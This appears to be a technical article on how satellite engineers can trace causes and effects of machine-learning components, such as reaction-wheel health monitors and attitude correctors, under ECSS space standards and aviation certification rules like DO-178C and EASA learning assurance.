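# Causal transparency of machine-learning models in satellite control and onboard health monitoring

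## Satellite control, fault handling and the three causal questions

Causal transparency, for a machine-learning model aboard a satellite, is the ability to identify what caused the model's output and what that output will cause in the rest of the spacecraft, and to check both by intervention. Before launch, satellite engineers have to show how a fault in one part would spread to others and what each component would do meanwhile. For a valve or a heater, they can argue from the design. They have less to argue from with a learned component, because its behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from written rules. Even when they can inspect all its parameters, they may be unable to explain why it raised an alarm.

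Researchers have proposed learned components to monitor the few spinning wheels that point a satellite, and to correct the pointing when those wheels degrade.

### How four wheels point a satellite

The attitude and orbit control subsystem (AOCS) keeps a satellite in its orbit and in the right orientation, or attitude. Sensors measure the attitude, software compares it with the attitude the mission needs and calculates a torque (turning force), and actuators apply that torque. The loop then repeats.

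Satellites usually use reaction wheels for fine pointing. A reaction wheel is a flywheel on an electric motor. When the motor speeds the flywheel up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other, because the total angular momentum stays the same. This uses electricity but no propellant. Three wheels are enough to control three axes, but engineers commonly fit four to have a spare and some freedom in choosing wheel speeds, as Penacho Riveiros, Bastianello and colleagues (2025) explain in *Physics-Informed Detection of Friction Anomalies in Satellite Reaction Wheels*. In a tetrahedral layout, the four spin axes point in different directions, so the software splits each torque request among the wheels, and one weak wheel can disturb the satellite about more than one axis.

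The wheels turn almost constantly, and their bearings wear. Wheel failures cut short or restricted the work of NASA's Kepler telescope, Dawn probe and Solar Dynamics Observatory. Changes in bearing friction usually come before such failures, but friction also jumps in healthy wheels, for example when oil collects in a small pocket of the bearing. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a rise in friction is a sign of a coming failure.

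What the interpreter has to go on is telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft records about itself. For a wheel these typically include spin rate, motor voltage, motor current and temperature. The sampling can be sparse: on the Saturn probe Cassini, according to *Determining Spacecraft Reaction Wheel Friction Parameters*, telemetry carried each wheel's spin rate once every four seconds and its drag torque once every eight. Where friction is not reported, an engineer can work it out from speed and current with the wheel's equation of motion:

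J · dω/dt = K · I − F

Here J is the flywheel's inertia, ω its spin rate, I the motor current, K the torque the motor gives per ampere, and F the friction, written as a drag on a wheel spinning in the positive direction. The left side is the net torque on the flywheel, and an equal and opposite torque acts on the satellite. Hacker, Ying and Lai (2015) report in *Reaction Wheel Friction Telemetry Data Processing Methodology and On-Orbit Experience* that, after a wheel on one of its second-generation satellites failed mechanically, the operator Globalstar began tracking friction from the ground in a similar way to get early warning of the next failure.

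### Conventional fault handling

Satellites already carry functions that detect a fault, locate it and respond. Engineers call them fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). In Europe the rules for them come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a joint effort of the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry.

Detection mostly means comparing a measurement with a limit, an expected value or its previous value. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025) forbids FDIR from acting on a single sample, so the software either waits for several consecutive readings, a delay called the confirmation time, or checks a redundant reading. *FDI(R) for Satellites* (Olive, 2012) describes Thales Alenia Space satellites on which certain sensor and actuator checks took about five samples, or half a second.

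Fault handling starts at the lowest possible level and moves to a higher one only if that fails. On Thales Alenia Space's telecommunication satellites, a unit first corrected its own small errors, such as a flipped bit. If that was not enough, the subsystem switched to a spare unit. Repeated alarms led to wider reconfiguration. At the highest level, hardware alarms put the whole satellite into safe mode, a minimal state in which it stays under control and waits for instructions. Pointing faults were handled in similar steps. If the measured attitude left its permitted range, the satellite switched to a less precise mode and tried again, and if that failed, it entered safe mode. Under the ECSS rules, operators on the ground are responsible for recovery from safe mode. Ludwig, Tuohy and colleagues write in *An Architecture for Trusted Long-Duration Satellite Autonomy* that days or weeks of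 work can be lost.

Little of this fault handling requires knowing what went wrong inside a unit. Olive notes that the spacecraft seldom needed to identify the fault on board, because the smallest replaceable item in orbit is a whole sensor, actuator or processor. The company's Earth-observation platform did not even isolate the faulty unit. When it detected any fault, it switched every unit to its spare and left the rest to ground controllers.

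The limit checks, though, are among the most transparent functions on board. ECSS requires that a satellite be able to report the full definition of every monitor, including the parameter, thresholds and filters, and that each anomaly report include a record of the detection function's input data. An operator can identify the reading, the limit and the number of repeats that triggered an alarm. A neural network that replaces these checks should make its alarms as easy to trace.

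Limit checks are poor at detecting slow degradation. ECSS calls for enough margin between a parameter's normal range and its limit to prevent false alarms, but a part can wear unnoticed within that margin. According to Olive, the faults that designers considered in 2012 were at least ten times larger than the measurement noise. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) argues that current practice, which relies on thresholds, confirmation times and human supervision, works for known failures but cannot anticipate slow or unfamiliar ones.

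### A wheel that wears out

Suppose friction in one wheel's bearing triples over some months. The drive electronics add current, up to a cap of 2.2 amperes, until the flywheel accelerates as commanded. The motor produces 0.05 newton-metres of torque per ampere. With these invented round numbers, the equation of motion gives the following results.

| | Healthy wheel | Worn wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0.005 N·m | 0.015 N·m |
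| Current to hold a steady speed | 0.1 A | 0.3 A |
| Current needed for a turn that takes 0.100 N·m | 2.1 A | 2.3 A |
| Torque delivered at the 2.2 A cap | 0.105 N·m | 0.095 N·m |

While the satellite holds its attitude, the worn wheel draws three times the usual current. This triggers no alarm because the current limit must allow for turns that draw 2.1 amperes even when the wheel is healthy. Pointing is not yet affected. In a demanding turn, however, the motor reaches its cap, the wheel delivers 5% less torque than the controller commanded, and the satellite drifts off target. The drift may trip a limit on pointing error, months after the telemetry first held evidence of wear, but that alarm will not identify the bearing as the cause.

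Ludwig and colleagues simulated a similar case with a larger rise in friction. They gave the reaction wheels of an Earth-imaging satellite about ten times the friction that the manufacturer specifies for new parts. They call the effect on the satellite modest, though it spoiled some imaging tasks. They then ran two existing anomaly detectors on telemetry from 50 normal orbits and three with the extra friction. A statistical detector that summarises recent stretches of data found the fault reliably. The other detector, a type of neural network that looks for unusual combinations of values, missed it. They think this was probably because the friction appeared as a pattern over time rather than an unusual combination at any one instant. Three faulty orbits are too few to rank the methods, but they show that replacing limits with a learned detector does not by itself ensure that wear is detected.

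### Two learned components

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds constants called biases, and passes each sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In symbols, layer ℓ computes

z_ℓ = φ(W_ℓ · z_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ)

where W_ℓ holds the weights, b_ℓ the biases, φ is the curve and z_ℓ is the layer's list of results, its activations. A single unit with weights 2 and −1 and no bias, given the inputs 0.3 and 0.1, forms the sum 0.5, which the common curve tanh turns into about 0.46. Training adjusts the weights and biases, over many examples, until the final outputs come close to the wanted ones. After training the weights normally stay put, while the activations change with every input. Nothing obliges any single weight to correspond to a physical quantity, as K in the wheel's equation does.

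Now put two such networks on the satellite with the worn wheel. One is a health monitor of the kind that Capelli and colleagues built, with about two million parameters. It reads 16 telemetry channels, four from each of four wheels. From healthy telemetry it has learned to compress a short window of data and rebuild it, and it raises an alarm when the rebuilt window differs too much from the real one. (They also add a readout of the network's activations, the "peepholes", meant to indicate what kind of anomaly it is and in which wheel.)

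The other network corrects the command from an ordinary control law by adding a term to it, so the total command is u = u_nom + u_NN. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, designed it to compensate for wheels that deliver less than their commanded torque, and simulated it on a spacecraft with four wheels in a tetrahedron. It is much smaller than the first network, with six layers of at most 15 units, and one layer keeps adapting in flight.

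The two networks come from separate projects, and the example assumes that they fly together. Systems like them are in demand, and ESA counts stronger on-board FDIR among the most urgent developments for satellite constellations. ESA says that FDIR is hard to build with machine learning because operational data are too coarse to train on and operating conditions are too varied to test or simulate fully beforehand.

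### Observing a current and forcing one

A structural causal model makes "cause" precise enough to calculate with. It consists of variables, an equation that sets each variable from its direct causes, and a rule for what happens when somebody sets a variable by hand. For the worn wheel five variables will do:

- F, the friction, depends on the state of the bearing.
- M, the torque demanded, comes from the controller.
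- I, the current, is (M + F) / K or 2.2 amperes, whichever is smaller.
- D, the torque delivered, is K · I − F.
- E, the pointing error a moment later, grows when D falls short of M.

The equations run one way, so friction affects current but not the reverse. The control loop feeds the pointing error back into the next demand, but the model avoids circular causation by treating the variables at each moment as separate from those at the previous moment.

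The do-operator represents setting a variable by hand. For example, do(I = 0.3) replaces the equation for I with the fixed value 0.3 amperes and leaves every other equation unchanged.

Let the satellite be holding still, so that M is zero, and let telemetry report 0.3 amperes. In this model only a friction of 0.015 produces that reading. The bearing is worn, the motor's effort goes entirely into overcoming drag, and the wheel delivers no net torque. Now let an engineer force 0.3 amperes through a healthy wheel instead. Friction remains at 0.005, the wheel delivers 0.010 newton-metres, and the satellite starts to turn. If one wheel in a hundred is worn, then

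P(worn | I = 0.3, M = 0) = 1, while P(worn | do(I = 0.3), M = 0) = 0.01.

The reading is nearly conclusive evidence about the bearing when it is observed, but the same reading is no evidence if it has been forced.

The distinction matters in practice. In telemetry from ageing wheels, high current goes together with poor pointing, and a monitor can make good use of that correlation. But using it to guide action, by cutting the current during a hard turn, would make the pointing worse because the wheel would deliver even less torque. The corrector always faces this risk because its output changes M. Nobody can set F in orbit, but Ludwig and colleagues could set it in a simulator, which is why they can attribute the failed imaging tasks to friction.

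All of this depends on how good the equations are. *On Attitude Recovery of Spacecraft using Nonlinear Control* (2020) recounts the loss of two reaction wheels on the GPS satellite Navstar 5 within four minutes. The wheels stopped at full motor voltage, and telemetry showed them drawing current without accelerating. With those readings, the equation of motion gives a very large friction. The bearings were suspected, but so were the drive electronics, where a switching fault could have sent a constant current through one winding of the motor. A model with no variable for the electronics would have attributed the failure to the bearing with complete confidence. The original investigator left the double failure unexplained and concluded that no single fault in either wheel could account for all the observations.

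A neural network is easier to treat this way because its equations are known exactly. Engineers can overwrite an activation or a weight in a copy on the ground, rerun the same input and compare the results. Taheri and colleagues write their controller as a structural causal model and apply the do-operator to its weights.

### Three questions under one phrase

The ECSS operability standard defines observability as the availability of information on the spacecraft's status, configuration and performance, which is much weaker than knowing causes. It does not define "causal transparency". The term covers three questions, and separating them is a working distinction that does not come from any standard.

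One of the three causal questions is what caused the fault in the spacecraft. On the example satellite, the cause is a worn bearing. Finding it takes physics, telemetry and sometimes test commands, and would be equally difficult without a neural network aboard.

One of the three causal questions is what in the model's inputs or internals caused its output. If the monitor raises an alarm, engineers can replay the same window with wheel 2's current set back to normal values. If the alarm vanishes, the monitor needed the abnormal current to raise it. This test doesn't identify the hardware fault, since a bad bearing and a bad motor drive can both push the current up. Conversely, identifying the fault doesn't explain the alarm. A ground team may establish that the bearing is worn when the monitor actually reacted to a temperature change on the same day. The monitor was then right by luck and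 may well miss the next worn bearing.

Hardware engineers use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to ask what a wrong output from each part will cause downstream. For a learned component, the answer depends largely on the system outside the network. A false alarm that only sends a report takes up some of an analyst's time, while one that triggers safe mode can lead to weeks of lost time. Ludwig and colleagues do not let their software switch permanently to a backup wheel on its own, and allow it only actions that are reversible or have limited, well-understood consequences.

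The corrector poses a subtler risk because it can do harm even when it works well. If it compensates for the weak wheel, the pointing error stays small and the bearing keeps wearing without triggering the old range check on attitude, the one alarm that would eventually have gone off. ECSS requires failure detection to be independent of normal control, and gives detection that uses different sensors as an example. Here the check would miss the fault even with entirely separate sensors, because it measures the same error that the corrector removes. Finding this problem requires a model of the loop around the network, including the wheels, the range check and the recovery actions, because the corrector's weights do not reveal it.

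## How space standards trace a failure from component to mission

European satellite builders follow three ECSS standards to work out how a failed part would affect the rest of the spacecraft. *Dependability* (2017) covers reliability, availability and maintainability, *Safety* (2017) covers harm to people, property and the environment, and *Software product assurance* (2025) covers software development and maintenance. All three editions were still in force in late June 2026, according to ECSS's *Active Standards*. The main changes in the 2025 software standard concern security, delivery and acceptance, not machine learning.

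ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidance on learned components but sets no requirements. Its working group writes that the existing software quality requirements suit deterministic control algorithms but not learning systems. It also reports that ESA and other space agencies had no finished standard for engineering and qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own. The group considers NASA quite advanced in using AI, citing the Perseverance Mars rover as an example.

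### Four levels of severity

An engineer lists the ways an item can fail (its failure modes), traces the effects of each, and assigns it a severity level. The same severity scale covers both dependability and safety.

| Level | Dependability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1, catastrophic | Failure propagation (only in analyses below system level) | Loss of life, life-threatening or permanently disabling injury; loss of the system, of a connected crewed vehicle or of launch-site facilities; severe environmental harm |
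| 2, critical | Loss of mission | Temporarily disabling injury; major damage to other flight systems, ground facilities, property or the environment |
| 3, major | Major mission degradation | (none) |
| 4, minor or negligible | Minor mission degradation or any other effect | (none) |

ECSS ranks failure propagation above loss of the mission, but only in analyses below system level, such as those of a subsystem or a single unit. A company that builds wheel electronics can tell what a short circuit would do inside its own unit, but usually not what it would do to the satellite's power supply. If the failure can spread beyond the unit, ECSS requires the company to rate it level 1. ECSS gives no reason for this, but the rule stops a supplier from playing down a failure whose consequences lie in someone else's equipment. The engineers who analyse the whole satellite then trace the failure further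 and judge it by its effect on the mission.

Engineers assign severity for the worst case, as if the satellite had no compensating provisions. In ECSS terms, these are the monitors, inhibits, back-ups and operating procedures that prevent a failure or reduce its effects. A suffix marks redundancy (R), a single point of failure (SP) or a safety hazard (SH). If the satellite has a spare wheel, but losing one wheel would end the mission without it, the entry is 2R.

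### From severity to software category

The worst consequence of a function's failure determines its criticality, from I to IV. Failure includes not acting, acting late, acting out of sequence and acting unprompted. The software's category, from A to D, depends on the function's criticality and on whether anything else could catch the software's errors.

| Criticality of the function | Category if the software is the sole means | Category with a compensating provision |
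|---|---|---|
| I | A | B |
| II | B | C |
| III | C | D |
| IV | D | D |

ECSS uses the category to decide which of its software requirements apply to a product, so a lower category can save a supplier a good deal of work.

A compensating provision lowers a program's category by one step, and adding more does not lower it further. The provision may be hardware, another program or an operating procedure. ECSS requires the supplier to demonstrate that it works in all conditions, apart from its own failure, and it must always have enough time to act. If the provision is software, it takes the category that the first program would have had without it. The strict requirements therefore move to the checking program, which can be much simpler than the program it checks.

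ECSS does not allow suppliers to use failure probabilities as a criterion for software's criticality category. It holds that software functions cannot be assessed quantitatively, because the way software is developed influences its dependability. A learned wheel monitor that catches 99% of the faults in a test set therefore stays in the same category as one that catches 80%.

Learned components fall under the same categories, although the ECSS handbook offers no guidance for category A.

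### The model as a black box

The working group uses "black box" in two ways. It first complains that many complex machine-learning models are black boxes, for which inspecting the code makes no sense. It later proposes that engineers deliberately treat the learned part as a black box when they assess the whole system, so that they can verify the system much as they would other software.

ECSS counts the steps that prepare a neural network's input and process its output as part of the learned constituent. For the health monitor that Capelli and colleagues built, the constituent would include the scaling of the telemetry channels, the network, the comparison of the reconstructed telemetry window with the real one, and the alarm threshold. From outside the constituent, an engineer would see only telemetry going in and an alarm coming out.

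The next step is an FMEA of this box. ECSS's *Failure modes, effects (and criticality) analysis (FMEA/FMECA)* contains the general procedure. For learned components, ECSS recommends as a minimum that engineers examine each module for each failure mode and determine the effects, first locally and then at system level. To help them find the failure modes, the handbook contains a taxonomy with two branches:

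- **Function:** the model does not perform its function, performs it wrongly, or performs it at the wrong time.
- **Input and output:** there is too much or too little data, a value is incorrect or outside its specified range, or the data type does not match (a 32-bit number where the software expects 16 bits, for instance).

Engineers can do this analysis before the network exists. As ECSS points out, the analysis concerns interfaces and how failures propagate, so it does not require knowing how the network will carry out its function.

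### An FMEA for the wheel monitor

Suppose the monitor on the example satellite flags one wheel as faulty, and on-board software then switches that wheel off and continues with the other three. The mission needs three working wheels. The entries below are invented, and in a real project the supplier and the customer would have to agree on how to apply the severity levels.

| Failure | Local effect | System effect | Severity | Mitigation |
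|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed fault (not performed) | No alarm while friction rises | The worn wheel stays in use, falls short in hard turns and may seize without warning | 2R | Conventional friction estimate from current and speed |
| False alarm (performed wrongly) | Alarm names a healthy wheel when none is worn | The software switches off a good wheel | 2R | Switch off only if the friction estimate agrees; ground can switch the wheel on again |
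| Late alarm (wrong timing) | Alarm comes after the wheel has begun to fall short of its commanded torque | The satellite drifts off target in hard turns and spoils images | 3R | Friction threshold below the level at which torque falls short |
| Wrong wheel named (performed wrongly) | Alarm is right that there is a fault, but names a healthy wheel | The software switches off the healthy wheel and relies on the worn one; if that seizes, two wheels are left and the mission ends | 2SP | Compare the friction of all four wheels before switching |

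The false alarm ranks at level 2 even though the ground team can switch the wheel on again, because engineers have to ignore both that operating procedure and the spare wheel when they assign severity. Most of the severity comes from the monitor's authority to switch wheels off. If the monitor could only send a report, a false alarm would rank at level 4.

Naming the wrong wheel is the worst of the four failures, even though only the wheel number in the output is wrong. The error takes a healthy wheel out of service and uses up the spare. The worn wheel is then a single point of failure, hence the suffix SP. A test that checked only whether the monitor raised an alarm when some wheel was faulty would count this as a success.

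A supplier who analysed the monitor as a separate unit would have to enter a higher severity, level 1, for both the false alarm and the wrong wheel. Each leads to the shutdown of another unit, which counts as failure propagation.

Input errors fall under the same four rows. If the current arrives in milliamperes instead of amperes, a healthy reading of 0.1 becomes 100, and a simple range check catches it. A current sensor stuck at 0.1 amperes passes every check on range, amount and type, but it can make a worn wheel look healthy, which leads to a missed fault.

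The worst entries are at level 2, so the function has criticality II. A monitor that is the only means of performing that function therefore belongs in category B. It needs a compensating provision to reach category C. The satellite's old limit on motor current does not qualify as one, because the worn wheel in the earlier example never trips it.

An estimate of friction works better. While the wheel spins steadily, the motor current gives a direct measure of its friction. In the hard turn of the example, the wheel begins to fall short when friction passes 0.010 newton-metres, twice the healthy value, so a threshold of 0.008 would give ample warning, since wear takes months. The supplier would still have to show that the check can handle the harmless jumps in friction that occur in healthy wheels, and if the check ran on board, its few lines of code would also be category B.

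ECSS advises engineers to start with the simplest model that could meet the need and, where possible, to try solutions without machine learning. If a threshold on friction catches worn bearings, a network is justified only by the faults that the threshold misses, such as unusual combinations of temperature, voltage and speed. The threshold can act as a compensating provision only for faults it detects, so it cannot lower the network's category for these. Unless some other check or procedure covers them, the monitor returns to category B.

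The satellite's other network, the corrector, adds to the torque command in every control cycle. If it went wrong, no ground procedure could intervene quickly enough, so only automatic onboard protection would meet the ECSS timing condition. One example is a safety cage, an architecture that surrounds a learned component with checks.

### Effects without causes

An engineer can trace what a wrong alarm does to the satellite without examining the model's internals. None of the entries in the table required doing so, and retraining the network would not change the listed effects or severities, provided that its outputs kept the same meaning and authority.

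The sample FMEA form in the handbook also has a column for the cause of each failure, which external behaviour alone may not reveal. ECSS requires suppliers to identify the origins and causes of failures as well as their effects. They can enter a worn bearing as the cause of a wheel failure, but for the monitor's missed fault the taxonomy provides only "function not performed", which restates the failure without giving its cause.

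An engineer would want to know when the monitor will miss a fault. In the simulation by Ludwig and colleagues, the neural detector missed the extra friction. An FMEA written beforehand would have had a row for missed faults, but it would not have shown that this detector would miss the friction.

ECSS notes that most machine-learning models with fixed weights are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. People still call them stochastic, partly because it is uncertain how they will respond to new inputs. Because the output is repeatable, a network that misses a certain pattern of wear can go on missing it for as long as the telemetry shows that pattern. The usual practice of waiting for several samples, which filters out a noisy sensor's single bad reading, does not help with this kind of failure.

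The problem gets worse in a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), an extended form of FMEA that ranks each failure mode by both severity and probability. The probability that the monitor misses a fault depends on how often the satellite produces telemetry that the monitor misreads. The error rate on a test set is a fair estimate of this probability only if the test telemetry resembles what the satellite will record over years, including telemetry from wheels more worn than any in the data. The working group lists probabilistic assessment among the main challenges of using machine learning in critical systems, because safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often define the key concepts differently.

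Testing can identify some of the missing conditions without examining the model's internals. ECSS suggests testing a model separately on important subsets of the data, which for this monitor might be cold wheels at low speed, and on data unlike anything in its training set. Some statistical methods direct testing towards inputs on which the model fails. In flight, a distribution check can compare incoming telemetry with the training data and flag telemetry that differs from it. An engineer who finds that the monitor misses wear in cold wheels can enter that condition in the cause column, even without knowing what in the network is responsible.

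The handbook's working group assumes that engineers need not consider any safety-relevant aspects during the training phase, which is hard to reconcile with tracing failures from component to mission. Training itself endangers nobody, since it only adjusts weights on a computer on the ground, but it largely determines the conditions under which the network will later fail. In the group's own example, a lunar lander uses a model to estimate its distance to the surface so that it knows when to fire its boosters. If some input values are too rare in the training data, the model can misjudge the distance, and the lander fires too late and crashes.

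### What ECSS asks of an explanation

Explainability seems the natural way to fill in the missing causes. The ECSS handbook defines interpretability as how far a person can understand the cause of a decision, and uses "explainability" only for methods that make opaque models easier to understand. The working group sees a greater need for both where mistakes have serious consequences, because a correct prediction may not be enough if people don't know how the model reached it. Its reasons include debugging, auditing and checking causality.

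The group advises engineers to favour explainable models when possible. They should start with simple ones, such as linear regression or decision trees, and accept a more complex model only if the gain in performance justifies it. The group adds that some applications gain nothing from explainability and can put performance first. It also warns that explanation methods give only a partial understanding of a model, so engineers should be careful when drawing conclusions from them.

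A reviewer could do little with this, because the handbook doesn't list the questions an explanation must answer, set a required accuracy, or give a test for telling a correct explanation from a plausible one. The working group says these are missing because research has not yet established what explanations are for, which properties they must have, and where their limits lie, particularly in certification.

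ECSS's advice on record-keeping may be more useful in practice for finding causes. When a safety cage rejects an output, ECSS suggests logging the inputs and outputs of both the model and the cage. It strongly recommends keeping the original model, or stable earlier versions of it, alongside the one in service. Engineers on the ground can then replay an alarm with altered inputs, provided they have the recorded telemetry and an exact copy of the flown model. Storage and transmission from orbit are expensive, so engineers must decide before launch which data to keep.

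Only compensating provisions can lower a software category, and an explanation is not one of the permitted kinds. It could count indirectly, by making an operating procedure work. Suppose the monitor reported which telemetry channel had triggered each alarm, and ground analysts used this to decide whether to switch a wheel off. The procedure would then be the compensating provision. The supplier would have to demonstrate that analysts using these explanations identified incorrect alarms in all conditions and in time, which is a much harder test than asking analysts whether they found the explanations helpful.

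### Two networks with the same blind spot

Engineers often protect a satellite against the failure of one unit by adding another. But ECSS recommends against using one learned component to compensate for another, because a common cause may make both fail.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Let each of two monitors miss 5% of worn bearings. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same bearing in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. Now suppose that 4% of worn bearings show a kind of wear that is absent from the telemetry used to train both monitors, and that both always miss it. On the other 96%, each monitor misses about 1.04%, independently of the other, so each still misses 5% overall. Then

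P(both miss) = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0104² ≈ 0.040.

As a pair, the two monitors fail sixteen times as often as a calculation that assumes independent failures would predict. Finding the difference requires comparing which bearings each monitor missed, because testing each one separately would not reveal it.

ECSS offers no measurements of how often networks fail together, so the rule is a precaution. It may be too strict for two networks with different designs, sensors and training data, which could share fewer blind spots. The working group allows some exceptions. In the lunar lander example, it mentions a second learned model as a possible back-up, though it prefers a classical algorithm. For radiation that flips bits in a model's parameters, it suggests voting systems or ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. That makes sense because a particle that damages one copy leaves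 the others intact, whereas a gap in the training data affects every copy. Whether a second network helps depends on the cause of the failure, which the taxonomy does not cover.

Shared physical resources can also be a common cause of failure. For category B, ECSS suggests that the model and the safety cage share as little hardware as possible, so that a single fault in a power supply or memory is less likely to disable both.

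The rule applies to the two networks on the example satellite, although they do different jobs. The corrector prevents the attitude alarm from going off, and replacing that alarm with the health monitor would mean relying on one learned component to compensate for a side effect of another. If engineers had trained both on the same simulated wheels, the monitor could miss a kind of wear that was absent from the simulator, while the corrector masked the wear's effect on pointing. The friction estimate is a better safeguard here because it is not learned and uses only the wheel's current and speed, so the corrector cannot mask the wear from it.

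## Why aviation certification demands traceable design

Another advantage of the friction estimate over a network is that an engineer can explain what every line of it is for. Aviation certification requires this for all but the least critical software. Developers must find any line that no requirement calls for and justify or remove it, even if the program has passed every test.

Aviation rules do not apply to satellites. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates fields covered by the EU's basic aviation law, such as aircraft, air traffic management and aerodromes. Satellite suppliers follow ECSS standards, usually because a customer's contract requires it. Aviation is still relevant because its regulators and manufacturers have worked out in more detail what makes a design traceable, where traceability is lost in a trained network, and what other evidence might replace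 it.

### From hazard to assurance level

Three documents cover most of the work on conventional airborne systems. Two come from the engineering society SAE International. ARP4761A (2023) describes how to assess safety, and ARP4754B (2023) covers the development of aircraft and their systems. The third, DO-178C (2011), covers software and comes from the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept it as a way to show that software complies with their rules.

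Engineers using ARP4761A begin with a functional hazard assessment. They take each function of the aircraft, ask what would happen if it stopped or worked wrongly, and classify the effect. They then use fault trees and FMEA to find which failures, alone or combined, could produce that effect. Under ARP4754B, they use the classification to set a development assurance level (DAL) from A to E. They also pass requirements down from the aircraft to each system, then to each item of software or hardware. At every step they check that the requirements are right and complete, and later that the finished item meets them.

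The level determines how much DO-178C demands of the software.

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives in DO-178C | Trace | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft and many deaths | A | 71 | To source code, plus a check of machine code that matches no source line | Every condition shown to affect its decision |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | B | 69 | To source code | Every decision taken both ways |
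| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | C | 62 | To source code | Every statement |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | D | 26 | To high-level software requirements only | None |
| No effect on safety | E | 0 | None | None |

As with the ECSS software categories, the severity of a potential failure determines the DO-178C level, and a good test score cannot lower it. The obligations on developers increase most from level D to level C. At level D, developers must show that the software meets its high-level requirements, but they need not explain the code. From level C upwards, they must also trace the code to detailed requirements and measure how much of it their tests execute. A trained network therefore conflicts with DO-178C much more at level C than at level D.

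### One requirement in written code

Suppose a supplier applied DO-178C at level C to the friction check on the example satellite. The system requirement is to report a worn bearing before it weakens the wheel in a hard turn. The supplier derives a high-level software requirement from this, which is that the software must raise an alarm after friction exceeds 0.008 newton-metres in five consecutive readings taken at steady speed.

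Low-level requirements must be detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without further information. There are three here:

- **L1:** calculate friction as 0.05 times the motor current, which holds at steady speed.
- **L2:** count consecutive steady readings above 0.008, and return the count to zero after any other reading.
- **L3:** raise the alarm when the count reaches five.

The programmer delivers this:

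```
1  friction = 0.05 * current
2  if steady and friction > 0.008:
3      count = count + 1
4  else:
5      count = 0
6  if temperature < -20:
7      count = 0
8  alarm = (count >= 5)
```

Line 1 traces to L1, lines 2 to 5 to L2, and line 8 to L3. Lines 6 and 7 don't trace to any requirement. The programmer added them during a cold test, when thick lubricant raised the friction in a healthy wheel and caused false alarms, and forgot to remove them. In orbit they would silence the alarm for any wheel colder than −20 °C, no matter how worn its bearing was.

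Tests based on the requirements may well miss this. Five readings of 0.17 amperes give a friction of 0.0085 and should raise the alarm, while five readings of 0.15 amperes give 0.0075 and should not. At room temperature the program passes both tests. Structural coverage, a record of which code ran during the tests, then shows that line 7 never ran. Under DO-178C, the supplier must find out why. The tests may be too few, a requirement may be missing, the code may be meant for another configuration, or it may not belong in the program.

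Coverage could miss the problem too. If somebody tests a healthy wheel at −30 °C, line 7 runs and, correctly, no alarm sounds. Every statement has then run and every test has passed. A reviewer who traces the code back to the requirements would still find the two lines, because no requirement accounts for them. The supplier could delete them or propose a new requirement to ignore cold wheels, and safety engineers would have to consider whether that requirement was acceptable.

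Engineers trace code to requirements to look for unintended function, meaning behaviour that nobody asked for. The trace exposes code that has no requirement, but it cannot reveal requirements that everyone forgot to write, so ARP4754B has a separate check for completeness.

### The same requirement in a trained network

A neural monitor could learn the same cold-wheel exception without anyone writing it. Capelli and colleagues trained theirs to reconstruct healthy telemetry. If that telemetry includes cold wheels drawing extra current because of thick lubricant, a network of this kind may learn to reconstruct high current at low temperature. It would then treat high current from a worn bearing in a cold wheel as normal.

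The code that runs the network is easy to trace. A short loop computes one layer after another, and a low-level requirement can specify its formula exactly. But the network's failure to recognise worn bearings in the cold is encoded somewhere in its two million weights, and the same loop would run a network without that failure. No requirement specifies the value of any weight, and retraining from different starting values would normally produce different weights that performed about as well.

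Test coverage does not help either, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, makes this point and adds that people cannot interpret the weights well enough to link them directly to requirements.

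The supplier can still trace the network's history. Records can show which telemetry went into the training set, how engineers prepared it and which training run produced the flown version. After a missed fault, an investigator could use these records to discover, for example, that the training set had no data from worn wheels below −20 °C. The records are weaker evidence than the written trace because they show where the weights came from but not what the weights do.

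*Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988 / ER-022, SAE International, 2021), a statement of concerns by a joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, reviews whether existing standards for software, hardware and systems suit machine learning. The committee later summarised the gap between conventional engineering and machine learning in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In conventional engineering, people write the design for other people to read and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the low-level design comes out of training, and nobody can trace it directly to the function's purpose.

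Besides traceability, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement covers gaps in training data, unintended behaviours that conventional verification is poor at detecting, outputs that designers and users find hard to interpret, and the uncertainty that a learned component passes on to the conventional systems around it. The committee concluded that existing standards do not give enough confidence on their own.

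### Learning assurance and two kinds of explanation

EASA's main guidance on machine learning is Issue 2 of a concept paper, published in March 2024. It is written for companies seeking approval and is not binding. Its central idea is learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also be robust and able to generalise, with generalisation meaning that it performs adequately on operational data it was not trained on.

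In practice, this moves much of the scrutiny from code to data and test results. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the guidance, developers set quality requirements for the data and check that the data meet them. They measure the model's performance on independent data and try to bound numerically how much worse it could perform in service. They must also show that converting the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded its behaviour.

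Explainability is a separate demand. EASA calls it a key property that any safety-related AI system should have, and distinguishes two kinds by audience. Operational explainability gives pilots, controllers and other end users understandable, timely information about how the system reached its result. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who need much more detail about the model's inner workings.

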